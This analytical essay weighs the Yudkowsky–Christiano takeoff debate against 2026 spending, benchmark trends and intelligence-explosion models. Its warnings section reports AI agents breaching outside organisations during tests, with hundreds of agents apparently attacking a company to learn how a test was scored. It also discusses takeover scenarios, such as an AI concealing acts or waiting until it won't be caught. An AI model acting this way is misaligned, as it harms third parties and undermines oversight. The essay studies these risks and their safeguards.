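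The effect on finished software is smaller. According to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by 30%. Yudkowsky raised this sort of problem in 2021, when he asked whether AI could double the speed of research if journal editors still worked at their old pace. Christiano replied that he meant the speed of the whole system, including its bottlenecks. By that standard, coding assistants have had a real effect, but a much smaller one than the share of code they write suggests.

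Christiano's forecast was right about the direction of change and about there being a useful middle stage. Yudkowsky's looser forecast of jumps and imitators didn't exclude either, so the outcome is only weak evidence against it. It is stronger evidence against the view that AI would stay a laboratory curiosity until it could replace programmers entirely.

### Spending

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed more sharply about money. When Yudkowsky asked Christiano what he meant by things getting crazy before the end, Christiano said that Google alone would be spending hundreds of billions of dollars on automating AI research. He also expected a massive expansion of chip manufacturing and huge speculative rises in the value of AI companies. He estimated that annual spending was then around $10 billion on AI research and $100 billion on hardware research, and expected something more like trillions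 later, with revenues probably in the trillions too. Yudkowsky said this sounded "pretty darn prohibited" on his model.

By 2026, spending had moved a long way towards what Christiano had described. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to raise their combined capital spending by 77%, from $410 billion in 2025 to $725 billion in 2026 (*Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*). At the same growth rate, it would reach almost $1.3 trillion in 2027. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI was seeking $30 billion at a valuation of $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March (*OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*).

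But capital spending pays for buildings, chips and power equipment, some of which serve customers or have nothing to do with advanced AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, planned to spend about $200 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet’s stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (July 2026). Only part of that could go towards automating AI research, so Google hasn't reached the level Christiano described. AI companies' revenues are also far below a trillion dollars.

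What Yudkowsky called nearly prohibited hasn't fully happened, but it looks much less far-fetched than it did in 2021. In the same reply to *Takeoff speeds*, he imagined an exciting result persuading a board to go all in and invest $100 million. The four companies together plan to spend about $2 billion a day in 2026. The comparison is partly unfair to him, because he was imagining one project's decision and not a whole industry's budget, but it still suggests that he expected the decisive system to come from a much smaller industry.

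Christiano had said that a sudden leap in spending to $1 trillion a year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view, so how suddenly spending grows matters as well as how much. An increase from $410 billion to $725 billion is enormous, but spending was already very high the year before. Investors have had time to put money into weaker systems first, as Christiano's argument required.

### World output

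World output has shown no sign of doubling in four years, which would take growth of about 19% a year. The four companies' capital spending rises by $315 billion between 2025 and 2026. World output is somewhat more than $100 trillion a year, so even if the whole increase were extra output, it would add only about 0.3 percentage points to growth.

Ordinary growth so far doesn't count against Yudkowsky or Christiano. Yudkowsky expected growth to stay near 5% a year until the end, and Christiano expected ordinary growth until AI was powerful enough to speed it up. If both thought an ordinary year in the mid-2020s was about 95% likely, observing one gives a likelihood ratio of 1 and shouldn't change anyone's view of which of them is right.

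In the earlier example of a small AI sector inside a slow-growing economy, the dividing line between slow and fast takeoff is AI-sector growth of about 3.2-fold a year. *OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue rose from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025. That is growth of at least 3.3-fold, very close to the dividing line.

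One company's revenue is a poor stand-in for AI's contribution to output, and such rapid growth may well slow down. But suppose AI's contribution did grow 3.3-fold a year. Two news reports citing unnamed sources put the annualised revenues of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $70 billion and $65 billion in the summer and early autumn of 2026 (Axios, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, and Reuters, *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*). Those revenues add up to about 0.1% of world output. The AI sector would have to reach about 80% of the size of the rest of the economy before the four-year doubling was complete, which would take more than five years at that growth rate. Until then, the test could come out either way.

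### Warnings and responses

*Takeoff speeds* predicted that incredibly powerful AI would arrive when "probably everyone is already freaking out". Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that people would freak out as they had about Covid, with regulators working at a leisurely pace and politicians not even discussing the measures he thought most urgent. Asked what things would feel like four years before the end, he imagined many people "looking around nervously and privately wondering if Eliezer was right", but nobody being allowed to wonder aloud.

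In 2026, AI agents broke into other organisations' computer systems several times during tests by their developers. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, investigated one of these cases and found that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on an outside company during a security test, apparently to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, August 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

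These warning shots led the companies to pause some of their work. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had paused part of its training for two weeks. After another incident in September, it said it would pause most other training and testing of its most capable models, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (September 2026). Anthropic suspended its external cybersecurity tests and paused some riskier training for several weeks, as it explained in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026).

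Yudkowsky's prediction about silence looks wrong. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called for the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. The pauses are also a better response than Yudkowsky expected. He thought operators would most likely mistake early danger signs for good behaviour, and he described the alternative, backing off, as death with "unrealistic amounts of dignity".

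Governments have so far responded more as he expected. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which has no legal force (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*, September 2026). Trump had said a few days earlier that the United States was not going to put on the brakes. In February, Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). It would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors. That condition is an example of the competitive pressure that gradual-failure stories rely on, although the company later paused some work.

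Christiano was therefore more accurate about whether people would see warning signs, and Yudkowsky about how strongly governments would respond. But the warnings are mostly compatible with Yudkowsky's view. He had written that a smaller precursor to a disaster would not surprise him at all, and that the world's reaction to it might be nothing like its reaction to the disaster. His example was someone flying a small plane into a building a year before the attacks of 11 September 2001.

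The incidents also don't test his argument that an AI would wait if it might get caught. METR's finding suggests that the agents were trying to understand a test, with no sign that they were trying to take over. The incidents are a useful warning about agents that break rules carelessly, but an agent patient enough to wait might not have taken part in them.

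## What capability measurements show about jumps

When Yudkowsky and Christiano debated takeoff speed in 2021, they had very few measurements of general AI ability. Researchers have since put well over a hundred systems on common scales, so they can now look for jumps directly. Whether a new system counts as a jump depends heavily on which earlier trend one compares it with.

### Years of progress gained at once

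Grace's measure of a jump, mentioned earlier, is a simple division:

size of jump in years = (new value − value the old trend predicted) ÷ old yearly rate

AI Impacts used this measure to find out how often technologies jump, as a baseline for expectations about AI. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported on 37 technological trends and identified ten events that each clearly added more than a century of progress at the earlier rate, plus another five that added between ten and a hundred years. Nuclear weapons are the most famous case, and the magazine Discover put their jump at about 6,000 years.

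The researchers found ten large jumps in 37 trends, but they had gone looking for jumps and had offered people between $50 and $500 for strong examples. AI Impacts (2015) therefore called its result a loose upper bound on how often similar technologies jump. The study shows that technology sometimes jumps, but it doesn't give the probability that AI will.

Dividing by the old rate of progress also makes jumps look larger in slow fields. A gain of 20 points is a 200-year jump if the old rate was 0.1 points a year, but only a 1.3-year jump if it was 15. AI has been improving so quickly that a new system could be much better than the last one and still count as only a small jump.

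### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Most tests of AI are useful for only a few years, because early systems fail nearly every question and later ones pass nearly all of them. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gets around this by combining many tests, or benchmarks, into one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula that connects a system's capability with its score on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

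A system should score 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. The slope is how quickly scores rise with capability around that point. Epoch estimates capability, difficulty and slope together from the scores alone, without release dates, so the method doesn't force progress to look smooth. Epoch then fixes the scale by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

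In September 2026, Epoch AI's pages gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 or 167. Epoch had fitted a trend line to data downloaded two days before Astra's release, and the line gave 165.3 for the release date. Even at 167, Astra was only about six weeks ahead of the line. The rise from GPT-5, released in August 2025, was 17 points in just under 13 months. That is about 16 points a year, compared with Epoch's estimates of 14 or 15 for the recent trend.

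Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, is a more interesting case. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174. The same trend line gives about 168, so the jump is

(174 − 168) ÷ 14 ≈ 0.43 years

or about five months. Epoch's 90% prediction range for that date ends at almost exactly 174, which makes the score surprising but not wildly so. Bogaart and colleagues called it "just one data point".

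Part of the gap may come from a change in method, because Epoch had revised its calculations a few days earlier. The revision raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra by two or three points, and it is now 169. If Fable 5.2's score rose by the same amount, Fable 5.2 was only about three months ahead of the old line. By 17 November, Astra was also one of the two highest-scoring models, so it must have been within five points of Fable 5.2, or about four months at the trend rate.

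Scores this high are also harder to estimate precisely. The formula places a system that scores 99% on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 at 22 points above the benchmark's difficulty, and one that scores 99.9% at 33 points above. One missed question can therefore change the estimate a lot. Epoch treats perfect scores as 99.9%. Tim H (2026) criticised this choice in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, about a week after Fable 5.2 came out.

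A straight line on this index doesn't mean slow progress either, because steady growth on the index is exponential growth in the odds of success on a benchmark. A 14-point gain multiplies those odds by about 19 on a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, and by about 3 on one with a slope of 0.08.

### The first reasoning models

The best candidate for a jump in Epoch's data is September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of them, o1-mini, scored 136.6, beating the previous record of 130, set by Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. The table shows the results of the jump test with four different baselines, calculated from Epoch's figures.

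| Earlier trend | Points a year | Prediction for September 2024 | Size of jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| From GPT-4 (March 2023) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 3.0 | 130.7 | 2 years |
| Epoch's line for non-reasoning models | 6.4 | 132.6 | 8 months |
| From Claude 3 Opus (February 2024) to Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.4 | 132.6 | 4 months |
| From Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the later rate for reasoning models | 14.2 | 133.3 | 3 months |

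The first baseline is so low because the record hardly moved for a year after GPT-4. Epoch's line for non-reasoning models includes models released as late as February 2025, so nobody could have drawn it in September 2024. The last baseline relies on hindsight even more. o1-mini's score is also uncertain, with a 90% range from Epoch of 133.0 to 138.0, so the jump measured against the non-reasoning line could be from three weeks to ten months.

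All of these figures are far below the ten years of progress that AI Impacts required for even a moderate jump. But that threshold is too high for AI, where a two-year jump would matter a great deal, though it would hardly matter in the length of bridges. At the current rate, two years of AI progress is 28 points, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and the best model of December 2025. A laboratory that made that jump alone would be in a very strong position.

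The evidence for a change of slope is much stronger. Epoch AI puts the rate at 6 points a year for non-reasoning models and 14 for reasoning models. Its April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, looked for a change of slope in four measures and found one in the index and some of the others. An earlier Epoch analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, dated the change to April 2024, before the first reasoning models came out, so the faster pace may have had more than one cause.

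Unlike a jump, which raises the level once, a steeper slope keeps widening the gap from the old trend. The old trend would have reached about 146 in November 2026. Fable 5.2 was 28 points higher, which put it more than four years ahead at the old rate. No single release had supplied more than a small part of that gain, but someone who checked the forecast only at the end would think AI had jumped.

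This difference matters for the sudden-takeover story because rivals have time to copy each step. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025 with a score of 139.7, overtaking o1-mini four months after o1-mini's release.

GPT-4 kept its lead for longer. No other company's model beat it until Claude 3 Opus, almost a year later, and then by only 0.3 points. A version of its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored 113 in June 2023, about 13 points below GPT-4. Epoch's trend analysis begins with GPT-4, so it can't show whether GPT-4 was a jump, though the delay before a rival beat it would fit one.

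### Time horizons

METR, the group that investigated OpenAI's agents, measures AI by the length of the tasks it can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long human experts typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. METR timed experts on a range of software tasks, gave the same tasks to models and estimated how the models' success rates fall as tasks get longer. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. The horizons of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024.

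METR updated its task set in January 2026, adding longer tasks and removing flawed ones. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* gives a doubling time of 196 days for the whole series but 89 days since 2024, a pace that would multiply the horizon 17-fold in a year. The commentary *METR Time Horizons* describes the new pace as about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. The UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months for a stricter 80% horizon, or about sevenfold a year. These analysts agree that progress sped up but disagree considerably about how much.

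The jump test also works here if the number of doublings beyond the trend is multiplied by the doubling time. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 320 minutes (5.3 hours). About ten weeks later, METR estimated a horizon of 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, an increase of 1.4 doublings. The recent trend would have produced 0.8 doublings in that time, so the model was about two months ahead of it. The long-run trend would have produced 0.4, which puts the model about seven months ahead.

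In March 2026, METR corrected an assumption in its model, which lowered recent values by up to 20% and brought the estimate for Opus 4.6 down from 14.5 hours to about 12. The horizon also depends heavily on how reliable the AI has to be. METR's original 80% horizon for Opus 4.6 was only about an hour.

METR has since come close to the limit of what its tasks can measure. Claude Mythos Preview, which it tested in March 2026, has a time horizon of "at least 16 hours". *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of results, describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the present tasks. Too few tasks are that long to show where a model starts to fail. Models with horizons of 30 and 300 hours would pass nearly the same tests, so a tenfold jump in this range could go undetected.

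### Tests that moved abruptly

Scores on individual benchmarks look much less smooth. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which humans can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September, less than six months after the release.

Epoch's formula explains part of this. Its methodology compares two benchmarks of the same difficulty, the original ARC-AGI and WeirdML. A system needs about 13 more index points to raise its score from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI, but about 35 on WeirdML. If capability grows at the same 14 points a year in both cases, that rise takes 11 months on ARC-AGI and two and a half years on WeirdML.

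But the rise on ARC-AGI-3 was too steep for this to be the whole explanation. Going from 0.5% to 62.7% multiplies the odds of success by more than 300. Opus 4.6 scored 155 on Epoch's index, and Astra scored about 12 points more. To fit the formula, ARC-AGI-3 would need a slope of almost 0.5, more than twice that of the original ARC-AGI. It may be an unusually steep test. Developers may also have improved the skills it needs faster than general ability.

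The software around a model also affects its score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation obtained using features OpenAI designed to manage the model's working memory. The foundation's standard setup produced the 62.7% on the same day. The difference between the two setups, measured in odds, is larger than all the progress since March. This is a reason for caution about any jump that appears on one test.

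Researchers had already argued over abrupt jumps in the scores of smaller models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it but smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted it. For example, small versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on a set of arithmetic problems, but performance rose sharply once the models were large enough.

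Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often produced the sharp rise. In a large collection of language tasks, more than 92% of the reported sharp rises appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores. A model that got four of five digits right earned nothing, the same as a model that got all five wrong. When Schaeffer and his colleagues instead measured how far each answer was from the correct one, GPT-3's arithmetic improved smoothly with model size.

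Suppose an answer takes ten steps and any mistake makes it wrong. If mistakes are independent, the chance of a correct answer is the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

The first column rises steadily as a model improves, but someone who sees only the second would report almost no ability until the first reaches about 80%, and then a rapid breakthrough. Small tests exaggerate the apparent jump. With 100 questions, a model that succeeds 0.1% of the time will score zero about nine times out of ten.

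All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, models did no better than guessing until their text prediction reached a certain quality, even with scoring that gave partial credit.

Sometimes the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters. The same arithmetic applies to the earlier example of an AI that has to hide 100 separate acts, which fails even if it hides 99 of them. Schaeffer and his colleagues showed that forecasters can often see such a threshold coming if they measure the individual steps, but the consequences of crossing it can still be sudden.

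### Whether a smooth measure can always be found

Yudkowsky objected to this kind of evidence on the grounds that somebody can always find a smooth curve afterwards, as in his remark about graphs of nuclear weapons. Anyone who chooses the measure, starting date and scale after seeing the results can make most jumps look smooth.

Current measures still leave researchers some choice of scale. Epoch AI takes the logarithm of METR's time horizons because this puts progress "on an approximately linear scale". This is a sensible way to study a trend, but the line is straight partly because Epoch AI chose that scale.

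Forecasts made in advance are a better test. The seven-month doubling time that METR published in 2025, projected from o3's 110-minute horizon in April of that year, implies a horizon of almost 5 hours for February 2026. Opus 4.6, released that month, had a horizon of 12 hours by METR's corrected figure, about nine months ahead of the forecast. The comparison is rough because METR had changed its tasks in between. Horizons grew faster than the old trend predicted, as METR had suspected they might. Epoch's line was more accurate for Astra and placed Fable 5.2 at the edge of its range.

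Two measures that researchers fixed beforehand have kept rising without a jump of even a year's worth of progress, although the pace has changed. Hindsight therefore can't explain all the smoothness, and Christiano's expectation has held up well on this point.

Yudkowsky also objects that a smooth curve may track the wrong thing, and this part of his objection is harder to answer. A general index averages skills, some of which may matter much more than others in a takeover. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* scored Astra at 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. A system could jump ahead in hacking or deception while its overall score stayed close to the trend.

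AI systems with high scores also aren't yet satisfactory employees. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 study in which Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Companies may therefore see little reason to replace people until AI passes some level of reliability, and then replace many of them quickly. The economic effect would then jump without a matching jump in measured capability.

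### What the trends say about later growth

Steady growth so far is evidence that large jumps are uncommon, but it is much weaker evidence against rare ones. Epoch's two trend lines include 23 models that set records for their type, and none was a year or more ahead of its line. This makes growth look somewhat steadier than it was, since Epoch fitted the lines to those same models.

If each new record had a 10% chance of being a jump of a year or more, there would be only a 9% chance of seeing no such jump in 23 records. With a 3% chance per record, the chance of seeing none would be 50%, so the data can hardly rule out that rate. At about eight records a year, that rate would mean a 22% chance of at least one jump each year. A person could therefore accept every point on Epoch's graph and still think a jump within the next few years is quite likely.

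The trends also don't show what sustains them. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts slower growth in 2026 or 2027, because reinforcement learning (training by reward) will by then take up a sizeable share of computing budgets and can't keep expanding as fast. Others expect growth to speed up as AI helps with AI research. Past scores are equally consistent with both forecasts, because the forecasts differ about what happens next. Yudkowsky's most confident predictions were about AI beyond the range anyone has measured.

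Even a real acceleration would take time to recognise. If the rate doubled tomorrow from 14 to 28 points a year, the best models would rise above the old trend line by a little over one point a month. Epoch's prediction range extends about six points above that line, so a typical record would take about five months to reach the edge of the range, and researchers would want several more before they were sure. They could recognise a takeoff that lasted years while it was still happening, but one that lasted weeks or hours, as Yudkowsky once estimated, would be over before they could confirm it.

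## Whether AI research done by AI can make smooth growth fast

AI progress could stay smooth and still become very fast if AI systems take over AI research. The time between improvements would then shrink or grow depending on how quickly further improvements get harder to find.

### A simple model of the loop

Suppose that a laboratory has a fixed stock of computers and that AI does all its research. S is the level of its software, meaning how much research the AI can do on those computers in a month. R is the total research behind that software so far. In the simplest model,

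S = R^r and dR/dt = kS

where k is a constant. The exponent r measures how well research pays: each time total research doubles, software doubles r times. If r is 2, doubling the research makes the software four times as good. If r is 0.5, it makes the software only about 1.4 times as good.

To double S, the laboratory has to multiply R by 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the one before, but the improved AI does research twice as fast. So

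length of a doubling ÷ length of the previous one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If r is 2, each later doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last, so the next three take 8.5, 6 and 4.2 months. An infinite number of doublings, including the first, would take only about 41 months in total. If r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months, which is ordinary exponential growth. The earlier version of Bostrom's equation, in which AI never got harder to improve, also ends up giving exponential growth. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last.

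| Month | Software level if r = 0.5 | If r = 1 | If r = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 12 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 24 | 3 | 4 | 5.8 |
| 36 | 4 | 8 | 68 |
| 40 | 4.3 | 10 | about 1,800 |

Computers have physical limits, so r would have to fall before month 41, when software in the last column would become infinitely good. But the column follows the same rule throughout and never jumps, even though software improves 26-fold between months 36 and 40.

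### What Christiano and Yudkowsky were disagreeing about

In Christiano's 2021 example, the doublings in research speed come six months and then three months apart. If "speed" means the percentage by which software improves each month, the model reproduces this pattern for any r above 1. That percentage doubles whenever the time left before the blow-up halves, and in his example the time left goes from 12 months to 6 to 3. So his example assumes that r is above 1 and gives no evidence for it.

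Christiano's main contribution was his argument that the doubling time would still be around a year when AI overtook human researchers. In the model, the length of the whole process depends heavily on this starting speed. If r is 2 and the first doubling takes a week instead of a year, the process takes 24 days instead of 41 months.

Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile is about the dividing line, which in the model is an r of 1. But crossing this line makes little difference for a long time. If the first doubling takes 12 months, software improves about 830-fold in ten years when r is 0.99 and about 1,280-fold when r is 1.01. After those ten years, the blow-up in the second case is still more than 130 years away.

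A pile reacts much faster because each generation of neutrons lasts only a fraction of a second, whereas a laboratory may need months to train a new model. The comparison illustrates how a small difference in r can eventually lead to very different futures, but it doesn't show that the change would be quick. A quick change requires r well above 1 or a short first doubling.

The model also bears on Christiano and Yudkowsky's argument over whether a slightly weaker AI would come first. With r at 2, a system half as good as the best one always does. At the end of the first year, that system is 12 months old. In month 40, it is only 12 days old, and a system a tenth as good is about two months old. Christiano was right that the weaker system would exist, but it might not exist for long enough to matter, as Yudkowsky argued, because hardly any company could build a business on it in 12 days and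 no government could write a law about it.

### Early forecasts

Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy quantified a broader version of this loop. He measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the computing power used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms. He guessed that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need 10,000 times as much effective compute as AI able to do 20% of them. His median estimate for the time between the two was three years, which implies growth of about 22-fold a year on average.

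*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* calls the size of this gap one of the three most interesting questions in the report, along with feedback and bottlenecks. The gap could be small, since human brains have only about three times as many synapses as chimpanzee brains. It could also be large, because computers can use speed and memory to do many tasks long before they can do the rest.

Davidson expected more spending, better chips and better algorithms to supply most of the growth at first. By the time AI could do 20% of the economy's cognitive tasks, he thought it would be speeding up AI research by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.8. The speedup would grow as AI took over more of the research, and in his simulations it shortened takeoff by a factor of about 2.5.

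He gave a takeoff of less than a year about a 25% chance, and still about 15% if progress was continuous throughout. He also found that takeoff would be faster if human-level AI turned out to be easier to build. When he cut the computing power it needed by a factor of 100,000, the chance of a takeoff of less than a year rose from 25% to 40%.

### Estimates of r

In the 2025 Forethought report *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Davidson asked what would happen if hardware stopped improving once AI could do all AI research. They used the same r as the simple model. A "software intelligence explosion" is the case in which r is above 1 and progress speeds up without new chips.

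Researchers can estimate r today by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. For example, algorithms of all kinds became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%. That gives an r of about 4, though Eth and Davidson advise being especially cautious about this figure. Epoch estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4, and its central estimate for computer chess was 0.8.

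Eth and Davidson guessed that r was between 1 and 4 for AI software, after allowing for improvements that these figures leave out. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because past researchers had ever more computing power for their experiments and researchers in this scenario would not. The lower range includes values on both sides of the dividing line. They put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60% if nobody stepped in to prevent it.

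Progress can be fast even if r is below 1. If r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software would improve 32-fold in about ten months, starting from AI that can already do all AI research. If r is 3 instead, the later doublings take 19 days, 12 days, 7.6 days and so on, and the whole process is over in less than three months.

Training time could slow both cases, because the best models take months to train. Eth and Davidson thought this would probably delay an explosion but not prevent it, since developers could use some of their gains to shorten each training run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 10% less time than the one before, any number of runs fits into 20 months.

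Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what would happen after full automation. In their simulations, software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in recent years, with a median of 8. They put r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2, and made it fall to zero as software approached its ultimate limit. They guessed that this limit was between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ times the starting efficiency, a wide range because so little is known about it.

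The formula can also account for researchers getting in each other's way by replacing 2^(1/r − 1) with 2^(p(1/r − 1)). Here p is below 1 if doubling the number of AI researchers less than doubles the pace of progress. When r is 2, lowering p from 1 to 0.5 delays the blow-up from 41 months to about 75.

Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that software alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year. They gave about a 20% chance to more than ten years of progress in one year, and about 40% to three years of progress within four months. They called the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the exact numbers.

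The 60% figure depends less on r than one might expect. The estimate assumes that software supplied half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress equals six years of software progress. At the median starting speed, eight times the recent pace, one year would bring eight years of software progress, more than the six needed, even without further acceleration. Someone who doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion could therefore still expect a very fast takeoff.

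### Whether a shortage of computers would stop it

AI researchers need computing power for their experiments, and thinking harder may not make up for a lack of it. Researchers at Epoch, quoted in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argued that if thinking and computing power don't substitute well for each other, faster progress can last only until computing power runs short.

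Economists often describe this with a formula in which a parameter, ρ, sets how easily one input can replace another. If thinking and computing power have equal weight and ρ is negative, then even an unlimited number of AI researchers can speed up progress by no more than

0.5^(1/ρ)

This limit is 32 if ρ is −0.2, close to the article's figure of about 30. It is 4 if ρ is −0.5, and 2 if ρ is −1. So the answer depends heavily on ρ, which nobody has measured well.

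A 30-fold limit on the speedup would rule out endless acceleration, but it would hardly make takeoff slow. At 30 times the present speed, two and a half years of software progress would take one month. A shortage of computing power would keep takeoff gradual only if progress depended on computing power much more than this limit implies.

One reply to the argument is to imagine a company with today's computers but only one researcher, who thinks slowly. If the same limit applied to him, an unlimited number of brilliant colleagues could speed up his research only 30-fold. Real companies with thousands of researchers presumably work more than 30 times as fast as he would. The limit therefore depends on how scarce computing power already is at a company relative to researchers, and the formula's equal weights are just an assumption about this.

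Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well researchers and computing power substitute for each other, and got opposite answers from two models. Researchers can easily make up for a lack of computing power in the main model, but hardly at all in the other, which differs in allowing for experiments to get bigger as the best AI systems do.

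There is some evidence that small experiments can be enough. Eth and Davidson point out that OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. But if new ideas work only at the largest scale, researchers can't test them with small experiments.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives a more pessimistic estimate. If computing power accounts for about two-thirds of what drives research and extra thinking for only the remaining third, holding computing power fixed cuts the effective returns about threefold, to below 1. Ho and Whitfill proposed testing this by giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets, which would provide much better evidence than past trends.

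People could be a bottleneck too. If AI did almost instantly all but the 5% of research tasks that humans have to do, researchers could spend all their time on that 5%, and research would become at most 20 times as fast. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of AI progress. Greater efficiency lets a company run more AI researchers on the same computers, but only greater capability reduces the share of tasks that AI can't do. The paper leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments.

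### Whether the loop already sustains itself

Since 2025, AI has been doing enough AI research for economists to start estimating the strength of the loop directly. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found that the loop was probably still too weak for AI progress to speed up on its own if companies stopped adding researchers and chips, though it seemed to be getting stronger.

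They multiplied three numbers:

strength of loop = return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability

If the result is above 1, progress speeds up without outside help. They put the return to research at 1, because algorithms had recently become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs also tripled. From Epoch's data, they estimated the third number at about 6.5 when they measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second number then has to be above 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index has to make AI research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach this threshold if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

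To estimate the actual gain, Cunningham and colleagues used an Anthropic survey in which staff reported being about four times as productive with Claude. Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than the model Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. The researchers thought fourfold was very likely too high, so the true figure may be lower.

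At 9% per point, the strength of the loop is about 0.56. Because this is below 1, the loop can't sustain itself, but it still multiplies the effect of added researchers and chips. In this model, as long as companies kept adding them, software progress would eventually be 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56), or about 2.3, times as fast as it would be without feedback.

This conclusion is sensitive to the inputs. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates from the paper: productivity gains of 1.4 to 2 times, from METR's survey of technical workers, and a tenfold yearly improvement in algorithms when gains from later stages of training are included. Every calculation assumes that AI gave no benefit in February 2025 and that research inputs triple each year.

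| Productivity gain from AI | Strength of loop if algorithms improve 3-fold a year | If they improve 10-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 2 times | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| 4 times | 0.56 | 1.18 |

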